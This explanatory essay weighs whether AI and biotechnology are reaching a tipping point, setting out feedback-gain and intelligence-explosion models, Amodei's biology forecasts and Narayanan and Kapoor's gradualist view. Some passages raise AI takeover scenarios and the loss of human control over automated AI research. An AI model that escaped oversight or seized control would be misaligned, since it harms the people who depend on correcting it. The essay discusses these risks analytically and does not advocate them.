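# Whether humanity is at a tipping point in AI and biotechnology, and how to judge claims of unprecedented change

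## What a tipping point is and how it differs from fast change

A tipping point is a threshold past which a change keeps itself going and becomes hard to reverse. Scientists, company heads and journalists now use the term for artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology (the engineering of genes, proteins and cells), and many of them think the two fields are bringing humanity to a turning point. Others think the change is fast but of a familiar kind. Judging between these views is hard, partly because people who announce a tipping point often mean something else by the term, and what they mean varies.

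The futurist Peter Leyden counts three simultaneous tipping points, in AI, clean energy and biotechnology, in a talk whose description the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. In Freethink's *What is The Great Progression*, solar power and electric cars have already passed their tipping points, having become mainstream goods that get cheaper every year. So for Leyden a technology tips when it becomes a cheap mass product. Zhang and Chang (2025), in *Generative AI in life sciences is helping us reimagine the future*, see "a true inflection point in the life sciences", by which they seem to mean that biology and computing are merging and discoveries are coming faster. They name no threshold, and they concede that drug development has no equivalent of Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

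GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September 2026 by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, makes a much stronger claim. It describes a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research even better. Chan and his colleagues think this loop could compress years of progress into months. Their summary doesn't use the phrase "tipping point", but their claim fits it best. Either this claim or Leyden's claim about cheap mass products could be true without the other.

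### Five claims that share a name

People use "tipping point" to make at least five different claims: that change is fast, that it is accelerating, that it has broken from its earlier trend, that it has become self-sustaining, and that this period will determine the long-run future. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a person can accept one and reject the next.

To show that change is fast, one must say what is being measured and over how many years. The Centre for Future Generations reports in *Introducing the Emerging biotechnology atlas* that, by 2021, laboratories were producing more genomic data every month than the Human Genome Project had produced in 13 years. The same field is slow by another measure. The Centre adds that researchers may conceive a gene therapy in weeks but then need months or years to make enough of it for patients. Some claims of a turning point compare two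 speeds. Teran, in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, puts AI and biology at a "critical juncture" because capabilities are outrunning governance, which would be true and worrying even if neither were speeding up.

Acceleration means the growth rate itself rises, so doublings come closer together. Evidence for it must include the growth rate of the same measure at two or more dates. A quantity that doubles every year is not accelerating in this sense, though each year's increase is larger than the last and may well feel like acceleration to people living through it.

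A discontinuity, or jump off the trend, is different again. Its size is the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate, so measuring it requires a decent record of that rate. In mathematics, for example, multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes a number of steps that grows roughly as n to some power, and from 1990 to 2024 mathematicians lowered the best proven power from about 2.3755 to about 2.3713. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a proof of 2.25 in October 2026, and that independent mathematicians have since written it up and extended it. At the earlier rate, that improvement would have taken roughly a thousand years. But a jump doesn't show that more will follow, because progress can return to its earlier rate or stop. In this case, the power cannot go below 2, because any method has to write out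 all n² entries of the answer, so at most 0.25 is left to gain.

Self-sustaining change is the hardest of the five to see in a chart of results, because the chart doesn't show what is causing the growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines acceleration as self-sustaining only if AI systems alone would be enough to speed up progress, with no increase in human researchers or computing power. At present, both are growing very quickly. The paper collects estimates that the total staff of leading AI companies multiplied by two to three a year over 2023–2025, and the stock of chips by about 3.3 a year. We would expect rapid progress from that growth with or without a self-improvement loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches the same view from a different model: fast growth is "neither necessary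 nor sufficient evidence" of self-amplification. It isn't necessary because a loop that has just crossed the threshold for self-amplification may at first amplify too slowly for anyone to notice.

This is where Bauschard's own argument goes wrong, I think it is fair to say, in an instructive way.

He lists six days of results from November 2026, including a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, though he says several of them are unchecked. He infers that the loop has already started, because some of the knowledge AI produces is used to improve AI. But such loops are ordinary, since engineers have long used computers to design better computers. A list of impressive results doesn't measure how strong the loop is, which is what matters. The term "recursive self-improvement", the usual name for AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, adds to the confusion because writers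 define it differently. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, noted in July that some writers use it for any feedback at all. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI development that runs without humans.

Some claims about turning points concern the long run. Adrian Woolfson, who co-founded a company that builds synthetic genomes, calls AI-designed genomes a civilisational turning point and a pivotal moment in the history of life on Earth in EdexLive's interview *The perils of playing God*. Supporting that claim would require showing that the effects will last, and that later generations could not undo them or would not have arrived at the same place anyway. Philosophers debate a strong version called the "hinge of history", the claim that people alive now have more influence over the long-run future than people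 at any other time. Finding a self-sustaining process wouldn't establish such a claim, since the process can die out. The claim also doesn't require one, since a war or a constitution can shape centuries without runaway growth.

### From neighbourhoods to ice sheets

Of the five, only the claim of self-sustaining change matches what "tipping" meant to the people who brought the word into social science. In 1957 the political scientist Morton Grodzins, writing about segregation in American cities, used "tip point" for the share of Black residents past which white families would leave a neighbourhood in large numbers. Around 1970 the economist Thomas Schelling turned the idea into a model in which each white household has its own limit on that share. When the household with the lowest limit leaves and a Black family moves in, the share rises slightly, which may push the next household past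 its limit, and so on. If each departure causes less than one further departure on average, the departures eventually stop. If it causes more than one, almost all the white households leave, even though most would have been content to stay in the original mix.

Climate scientists took up the term in the 2000s for parts of the Earth system that a little extra warming could push into a different state. The Greenland ice sheet is a standard example. As the ice melts, its surface sinks into lower and warmer air, so it melts faster, and past some point the loss would continue even if the warming stopped. This change involves feedback and irreversibility, but it would hardly be sudden, since it would take at least centuries. In everyday talk about technology, however, "tipping point" has come to suggest suddenness.

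### Why an exponential curve has no special point

Many charts of AI and biotechnology show roughly exponential growth, in which a quantity grows by the same proportion every year. Starting from x₀ and growing at a continuous rate g, it reaches

x(t) = x₀ · e^(gt)

after t years. The time it takes to double is ln 2 / g, or about 0.69 / g, and this time never changes. The stock of chips makes a handy example. A quantity that multiplies by 3.3 each year has g = ln 3.3 ≈ 1.19, so it doubles every 0.58 years, or about seven months. However startling that is, it contains no acceleration.

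The "knee" of an exponential curve, where it seems to turn from flat to steep, depends on how the chart is drawn. Waiting s years multiplies the whole curve by the constant e^(gs), which has the same effect as relabelling the vertical axis, so all stretches of equal length have the same shape once rescaled. If something doubles every year and its last ten years are plotted on a square chart whose top is the latest value, the line reaches 45 degrees about 2.8 years before the right-hand edge. The curve therefore seems to bend upward about three years before the chart ends, whatever the end year: in 2023 on a chart that ends in 2026, and in 2003 on one that ends in 2006. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, the curve is a straight line with no knee.

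Two other kinds of growth do have special points. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with size, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first takes ten years, the next five, the next two and a half, and so on, then infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years, and the fitted curve goes to infinity at a finite date. No real quantity does that, so such a curve is best read as a sign that growth will have to depart from it before that date. Logistic growth follows an S-shaped curve. Early on it is very hard to tell from exponential growth, but it then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Of these curves, only the logistic has an inflection point in the mathematical sense. It comes at half the ceiling, where the yearly gains start to shrink, whereas Zhang and Chang presumably meant a point where gains start to grow.

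### How much feedback it takes

The threshold in a real tipping point is a matter of feedback, and the arithmetic is short. Suppose that one unit of improvement in some technology causes k further units, because the improved technology helps people to improve it again. Call k the feedback gain. The k units cause k² more, those cause k³, and the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. (If the total is S, then everything after the first term is k times S, so S = 1 + kS.) A gain of 0.5 doubles the original improvement. A gain of 0.9 multiplies it by 10, and 0.99 by 100. At 1 the sum has no limit, and the process no longer needs a push from outside.

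So change can speed up greatly without a tipping point. Raising the gain from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the effect five times as large, but the process still dies down when the outside push ends. People who lived through it could reasonably say that things had changed beyond recognition, even though the change was not self-sustaining.

For AI, Cunningham and colleagues calculate the gain by multiplying three quantities. The first is the return to research, roughly how much more efficient AI software becomes for a given increase in research effort. The second is how much research effort increases when AI systems become more capable, and the third is how much more capable the systems become when the software is more efficient. A low value for any one of these can keep the gain low. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score for each AI model, they calculate that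 a one-point rise would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself. They estimate that the figure has been about 9% since AI coding agents appeared, and they say it seems to be rising. If those figures are right, the gain is 9/15, or 0.6. If it stayed there while the numbers of researchers and chips kept growing at a steady rate, software efficiency would eventually improve 2.5 times as fast as it would with no loop. The inputs are shaky, and Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation a back-of-the-envelope one, so the 2.5 is better taken as an illustration than as a measurement.

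Crossing the threshold is also less dramatic, at first, than the word "explosion" suggests. Burtsev uses a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use for a disease, which is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When this number is above 1, small gains grow from one generation of AI systems to the next. But each gain has to pass through a development cycle before it can help with the next one. In his model, this means that an extra gain cannot grow faster than ln R / τ per year, however much research effort goes in, where R is the reproduction number and τ is the length of the cycle in years. With R at 1.2 and a six-month cycle, the limit is about 36% a year, so a small extra gain would take nearly two years to double. With R at 3, it would take less than four months.

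A process can also fall back below the threshold. Progress gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, and in Burtsev's model this can end a period of self-amplification. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and attribute them to limits on how much can be improved. If a piece of software already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, for example, AI can at best double that efficiency. They also distinguish skill at improving algorithms from the broader abilities that matter to the economy, and the first could become self-amplifying without the second doing so. That would be a real tipping point inside a few companies, but people elsewhere might notice little of it.

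### Three positions

*When AI Builds AI*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how observers interpret the same facts differently. Some see AI tools in research as the early stages of the "intelligence explosion" that the computer scientist I. J. Good described in the 1960s, a rapid and self-sustaining rise in AI capability. Others see the tools as about as momentous as the move from machine code to modern programming languages. The first interpretation fits the position that a tipping point is near, because once AI systems do most of the research on AI, progress will sustain itself and drive advances in biotechnology and much else. The second fits the position that the change is large but gradual, because new tools have to pass through laboratories, clinical trials, firms and public institutions, which all take time. A third position is that the last few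 centuries as a whole are the break with the human past, and that AI and biotechnology are their latest episode.

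## The case that a tipping point is near

The argument that AI will set off a self-sustaining process dates from 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good published it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) quotes the passage. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which would be better still at designing machines, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind.

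He also thought that this would "unquestionably" happen, but his premises show only that the first machine could build a better one. If each improvement is smaller than the one before, or takes much longer to find, progress gradually stalls, however clever the first machine was. Much of the later work on the subject is an attempt to fill this gap in the argument.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, popularised the word "singularity" for the idea in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He argued that animals adapt by natural selection over many generations, whereas humans can picture the result of an action before they try it, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought minds that ran such simulations much faster still would bring a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. He used "singularity" to mean a point past which our present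 ways of understanding the world stop working, so his claim is more about prediction than growth. Besides AI, his possible routes to superhuman intelligence included biologically improving the human brain.

The version of the argument that people defend in 2026 requires less of the machine than Good's did. An AI system would have to surpass humans only at AI research, and it needn't be a lone genius, because a company can run many copies of it. According to GovAI's summary of the September paper by Chan, Hinton, Bengio and colleagues, thousands of people now do research on the most advanced AI systems. Copies of a capable enough system could add the equivalent of millions more. The modern argument is therefore mostly about the quantity of research labour, which makes it possible to put numbers on Good's gap.

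### Returns to research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether software progress could speed up if AI systems did all the research on AI software while the stock of chips stayed the same. The research organisation Forethought published their paper, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, in 2025.

The model uses two quantities. The first is software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given stock of chips can do. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, which doubles the research effort. The second is the return to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort (all the research done so far). The faster good ideas get harder to find, the lower r is.

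Suppose r is 1.2. One doubling of efficiency then requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78. The next doubling requires the same factor again, starting from a larger total, so it takes 1.78 times as much new research as the last one did. But there are now twice as many AI researchers to do it. The time needed is therefore 1.78 / 2, or 0.89 times what it was. For any r, each doubling takes

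2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. When r is above 1 this number is below 1, so doublings come closer together on the same chips. When r is 0.7 the number is 1.35. Research effort still doubles every time, but the work gets harder faster than the workforce grows, and progress slows down. The table shows how much this matters for ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, if the first one takes six months.

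| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 3 | 0.63 | 1.3 years |

This is the same threshold as the feedback gain of 1 at which a process becomes self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the present gain at 0.6, with people still doing much of the research. If AI did all of it, research effort would rise one for one with efficiency, and the gain would equal r.

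Ord derives the threshold from a standard equation in growth economics, in which the growth of technology A depends on the number of researchers L:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β)

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher, and β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work when many people do research at once. If the researchers are AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips C, then L = C · A, and the right-hand side grows as A^(1 + λ − β). Growth is faster than exponential when that exponent is above 1, which means λ is greater than β. Eth and Davidson define r as λ / β, so in their terms the condition is that r is above 1. Ord uses r for the whole exponent, so his numbers and theirs aren't interchangeable. The table also leaves out the effect of duplication on doubling times. With λ below 1, each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r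 − 1)) times as long as the last. At r = 1.2 and λ = 0.5 that is 0.94, compared with 0.89 without duplication, so the process still accelerates, but more gently.

Researchers estimate r from past improvements that humans made to software. If a program's efficiency tripled every year while cumulative research effort grew 2.5 times a year, r would be ln 3 / ln 2.5, or 1.2. Both inputs are hard to measure. Estimates for particular kinds of software, such as chess engines and image recognition, fall on both sides of 1, and Eth and Davidson leaned towards a value above 1 but acknowledged that the data are thin. The people who improved AI software in the past also had more chips to experiment on every year. If some of the gains came from bigger experiments, an estimate that attributes them all to researchers is too high for a world in which the number of chips stays fixed.

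However, Ord treats the model as something of a lower bound, because it describes an explosion in efficiency, or in labour, rather than in intelligence. The AI researchers in it become more numerous but no smarter. Real AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter, and presumably would whenever that was the better use of their time.

### How long each cycle takes

The table's row for r = 1.2 shows hyperbolic growth, and the curve would reach infinity after about 4.6 years. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects that. The usual explanation is that growth will hit some ceiling first. His own paper adds a different reason related to time.

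The equation treats research as a continuous flow in which every improvement helps immediately. In practice, as in Burtsev's model, each gain must first pass through a development cycle, whose length Ord calls the generation time. If generation times have a minimum above zero, only finitely many generations fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so the curve cannot reach infinity at any date. For the curve to reach infinity, generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough that their sum stays finite. Halving them each time is fast enough, but shrinking them as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on is not.

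The size of each step matters far less than how quickly the steps get shorter. Ord describes a loop whose step times shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Its gains grow faster than any ordinary exponential, but it never reaches infinity in finite time. Another loop does, even though each gain is smaller than the last, because its step times shrink slightly faster.

Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to shrink like that. Some of the feedback loops in AI take seconds, such as rewriting the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Others take months, such as redesigning the main training run, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips might take decades. The loops that take seconds cover only a tiny part of what makes AI better, so they would soon run out of improvements if nothing else changed.

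Instead, he considers a sequence of phases plausible. Growth starts at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and the growth rate rises, which is a true acceleration. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth continues exponentially at a constant, much higher rate. Finally, it levels off when it reaches some limit of the hardware, the methods, the training data or intelligence itself. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) derives ceilings on the speed of improvement from the electricity supply, cooling and data bandwidth of computing facilities.

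None of this weakens the case for a tipping point much, because the case doesn't depend on progress becoming infinitely fast. GovAI's paper is about years of progress happening in months. Ord himself notes that a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would deliver a decade of progress every year and bring many of the same dangers.

His other result is that, unless one assumes a particular equation, returns measured over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because what happens later can make up for an early shortfall or undo an early lead. He would still count measured returns above the threshold as some evidence for an explosion, but near the threshold small differences in returns have enormous effects. In the table, raising r from 0.7 to 1.2 shortens the time from 27 years to three, and the measurements are probably too rough to tell those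 two values apart.

### Fifty years of biology in five

The best-known version of the claim about biotechnology comes from the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, who began his career as a biologist and now heads the AI company Anthropic. He predicted that once AI systems are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, they could produce in 5 to 10 years the biological and medical progress that human biologists would have made in 50 to 100. He meant AI that does all of a biologist's job, including choosing experiments and directing the people or robots that carry them out, rather than only analysing data.

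The argument for a tenfold speed-up is that a few discoveries can each speed up thousands of other projects. According to McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, Amodei thinks that a small number of these enabling discoveries account for more than half of all progress in biology. Examples are CRISPR, which lets researchers edit chosen genes, and mRNA vaccines. McCarty, who edits a biology magazine, makes the same point about routine methods. The United States has more than 500,000 life scientists, so even a 10% gain in the speed of a method like copying DNA could save millions of hours a year.

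Amodei argues that the number of enabling discoveries is limited largely by talent. The same few researchers tend to make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. The findings needed for a discovery also often go unused for a long time. Scientists had seen the repeating DNA sequences behind CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s, about 25 years before anyone turned the system into a tool for editing genes. If biology is held back by a lack of people able to see such connections, millions of tireless and very able AI researchers should find many more of them.

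Amodei concedes that cells grow and chemicals react at their own speed, good data are scarce, living things are very complicated, and clinical trials take years. McCarty thinks the first three of these limits are more serious than Amodei allows. Inserting a piece of DNA into cells, a step in most of molecular biology, can take up to a week. The only reliable way to find out whether a gene from a common weed will produce a working protein in the gut bacterium *E. coli* is to try it. AI could learn to predict this, but only from far better data, which would first require faster experiments.

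McCarty's objection seems right about the near term, but it is less clear that it defeats Amodei's prediction, which doesn't require every experiment to run ten times faster. Progress also speeds up if researchers stop doing the wrong experiments or run many more at once. These changes help less when each step has to wait for the last, and the tenfold figure is Amodei's judgement of how these factors balance out.

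Even if the figure is right, it describes a large rise in the rate of biological progress driven by AI, not a tipping point in biology itself. Better medicines do little to improve AI, so there is little feedback to keep the process going by itself. The biological half of the claim therefore depends on AI becoming good enough at biology, and Ord gives a reason not to take this for granted. Much of AI's recent progress has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Even with unlimited computing power, systems trained this way might do poorly in fields without such a check, and much of biology has none until somebody runs the experiment.

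### A threshold that doesn't depend on growth

Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote the paper on intelligence explosions, made a different argument in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, made a similar one in *The Coming Wave* (2023). For most of history, killing millions of people took an army or a state. Biotechnology and AI may give small groups that power, because both are getting cheaper and easier to use, and because a single success, such as a virus or a piece of software, can copy itself. At some point, the number of actors who could cause a catastrophe would go from a few to very many.

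The risk of someone starting a deadly pandemic depends heavily on how many people are able to. Suppose, for illustration, that each of them has a one in ten million chance of doing so in any year. If 10,000 specialists have the ability, the chance that at least one of them does it is about 0.1% a year. If ten million people have it, the chance is about 63%. This increase doesn't require anyone to become more malicious or progress to speed up. A single tool that removed the need for expert training could cause it. The people who gained the ability might also each pose a greater risk than the specialists, who have spent years in institutions that screen and supervise them.

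In June 2026, Amodei applied this reasoning to current systems in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writing that in four years AI models had gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He considered the danger from AI-assisted cyberattacks to be real already, and Free Press Journal's *Biological Risks May Soon Follow* takes its title from his next warning. The biological danger is less certain because making a pathogen takes materials and equipment that a chatbot can't supply, as well as practical skill, while breaking into a computer requires only a computer. People can also build defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or stockpiling vaccines.

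Unlike Good's threshold, this one involves no feedback, and it may not be permanent if defences catch up, though nobody can make a method secret again once it is public. It appeals to those who think a turning point is near because it doesn't depend on r. Someone sure that r is 0.7 could still believe the next few years are unusually dangerous.

### Who holds the view, and how firmly

The September paper has the most impressive group of authors. The more than twenty names include Hinton and Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI; Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Eric Horvitz, the chief scientific officer of Microsoft. They signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Eth and Davidson also co-wrote the GovAI paper, so it isn't independent support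 for their model.

The claim is more cautious than the headlines. GovAI's summary calls the evidence "preliminary" and concludes that the feedback loop *could* overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. InfoCom reports that the authors also accept that these obstacles, or a shortage of hardware, could stop an explosion or prevent it altogether. They argue for acting now because, if an explosion did happen, AI could advance faster than society adapts, people could lose control of automated research, and a company or state could turn a small lead into a decisive one. Governments would then have very little time to respond, which is the worry behind the title of Stan (2026), *The window for action may close*. This argument can persuade even someone who thinks an explosion is fairly unlikely.

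Amodei's claims have become stronger over the year. In January he wrote that humanity was entering a "rite of passage", in an essay previewed by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). By September he thought that the process had begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that "since roughly this summer, AI has been advancing drastically faster", mainly because of AI's growing ability to build its successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is more guarded, and treats AI that can fully build its own successors as a future development. The two statements are compatible if AI is already helping to build its successors but people are still essential to the work.

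Amodei's statement is reasonable evidence that something changed inside Anthropic, but measurements are needed to establish how much changed and how much of it was due to AI. He sees internal results that outsiders don't. He also runs a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public in November and could benefit if people think its product is about to change the world. On the other hand, he used the claim to argue for slowing his own industry down. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

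Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped develop the standard method of training AI models on human feedback, holds the most alarming view. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AI systems within 6 to 12 months. He hasn't always predicted an explosion. In 2018 he argued that AI would probably transform the world through fast but continuous change, not a sudden leap. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who forecast AI progress at the AI Futures Project, moved in the same direction in late 2026. But they say their biggest reason was METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up work at Anthropic, and Mowshowitz presents Christiano's predictions as a reaction to the same report. Experts who change their minds over one report provide much less evidence than the same number who reach a conclusion separately.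 Mowshowitz shares most of their worries but thinks some people are now overreacting. He puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

People who agree that a tipping point is near disagree about what to do. Christiano wants a pause until safety and security are much better. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in late November, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes speed limits instead. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes one of them, a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. It also quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

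In Ord's terms, such a wait would set a minimum generation time, which would rule out growth towards infinity through that loop, but not very fast growth. With a wait of 90 days, four generations would still fit into a year, and if each were twice as efficient as the last, software would become sixteen times as efficient in that year. The wait would keep progress slow only if the gain from each generation were small, and it doesn't limit that gain. Amodei's plan addresses this with a separate rule, under which companies would have to meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

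## The case that the change is large but gradual

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, gave the gradual view its best-known form in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI remains a tool under human control, and that its largest effects take decades because people and institutions have to change before they can make full use of it. Electricity and the internet are normal technologies in this sense, so a normal technology can still change almost everything about how people live and work. In Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, an interview from July 2026, Narayanan says AI may do for mental work what earlier industrial revolutions did for mechanical work, but he doesn't expect that to happen in a year or two.

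Someone can hold this view without thinking AI is overhyped. They can accept every result a laboratory announces and still ask how long it will take to reach a hospital or a tax office. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, some of them became more sympathetic to the idea of AI as a normal technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told these new supporters that they might have misunderstood it.

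### Four stages with different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a discovery to a changed economy into four stages. Researchers improve the methods, companies turn them into products, individuals start using the products, and finally organisations, laws and habits adapt. Narayanan, in slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, gives each stage an example, a way to measure it and some obstacles, roughly like this:

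| Stage | Example from software | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Applications | A code editor with AI built in | Trials with professionals | Products that can do a task but not reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn, and safety |
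| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

A benchmark score is evidence about only the first row of the table. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but a lawyer's job doesn't consist of answering exam questions. Narayanan and Kapoor think this problem is general, because the tasks that are easiest to score tend to be least like professional work.

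Their model for the last row is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept everything else, and they gained little. The large gains came after they realised that electric power can go wherever a machine needs it, which let them lay out the factory around the production line. That took new buildings, new ways of training and hiring, and a lot of experimentation. The economic historian Paul David found that the benefits barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote that the pair's newsletter published in July, Narayanan compares the failed engine swap to the hope that AI agents will be "drop-in replacements"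 for workers. He thinks adaptation has not really started even in software, where programmers adopted AI agents early.

Electricity is a single historical case, so it can't establish a general rule. It also needed wires and motors, whereas a new AI model can reach millions of people on the day of its release. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay responds that reaching people is different from changing how they work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. These figures are more than two years old, so they illustrate the difference better than they describe the present.

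Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why caution is reasonable. It looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it relied partly on doctors having already recognized the condition.

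The same caution also slows learning by trial and error. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned in a few hours to beat any human at chess by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop: better driving allows more realistic tests, and those tests provide better data. But this took over two decades, because a car can't crash a million times to learn what not to do.

Even when AI does a task well, the job built around it may survive. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years. Narayanan points out that forecasters now expect radiology to grow for decades. He says this growth doesn't seem to depend on any identified ability at which radiologists still beat AI, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

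### Concessions, critics and the events of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, accept that methods could improve suddenly, and allow that recursive self-improvement might speed up the development of methods without limit. They present their view as the median outcome, give no probabilities, and leave out military AI. They also stake their view on predictions, including that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They wouldn't count persuading people to give small sums to charity, because people often do that willingly.

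Some critics object mainly to the name. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a forum post, argues that a world in which chief executives hand most big decisions to AI hardly sounds normal. That is a fair objection to the word "normal", but it doesn't address the argument about speed. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be right, but it has no bearing on whether the essay's claims are correct.

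The journalist Derek Thompson makes a more serious objection in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), arguing roughly that AI is normal for jobs but not for danger. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) reply in *AI as Normal Technology* that they never based their conclusions about jobs and misuse on the same argument. Slow adoption explains why jobs change slowly, but it does not protect against misuse, because an attacker need not wait for organisations to change how they work. For misuse, they rely on the separate claim that societies can strengthen their defences without extraordinary restrictions on AI companies. A reader can therefore accept their economic argument and still reject their argument about safety, as Thompson does.

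They have responded to the year's announcements by asking for details. In May 2026 Google said that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues noted that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, that students often build simple operating systems as an exercise and solutions are public, and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. They still accepted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck.

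In September Anthropic published a chart of how much of its own research AI now leads. Narayanan answered that delegating a task is different from automating it, and that several more steps separate automated tasks from an intelligence explosion. He cited software as a precedent. A year earlier, many people expected that once AI wrote nearly all the code, output would increase enormously and software engineers would become obsolete. Many teams have since reached that point, but they ship software only moderately faster, they still need engineers, and the benefit to users is unclear. He expects AI research to go the same way, with AI doing any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task, and people doing the essential work between tasks that is hard to specify.

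One part of the position has changed. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their argument would apply no matter how fast methods improved. In the July 2026 keynote, Narayanan says the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. This new exception covers the case that worries people on the other side, although he still doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

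### Why the slowest step matters

Narayanan's guess about the work between tasks matters so much because of a piece of arithmetic. Computer engineers call it Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the idea in 1967 to explain why adding processors to a computer has limited benefits. Suppose a job takes an hour. A share s of that hour goes on work that a machine can now do k times faster (k is a speed-up here, not the feedback gain). The rest takes as long as before. The job now takes (1 − s) + s/k hours, so the overall speed-up is

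1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

| Share of the work sped up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Doing half the work ten times faster makes the whole job only 1.8 times faster, and doing that half instantly would only double the speed. If 90% of the work took no time, the whole job would go only ten times faster. A necessary step that limits the speed of the whole job is called a weak link. Amodei's tenfold speed-up in biology would therefore require AI to speed up or eliminate at least 90% of the time that research now takes, so it depends heavily on slow steps such as clinical trials.

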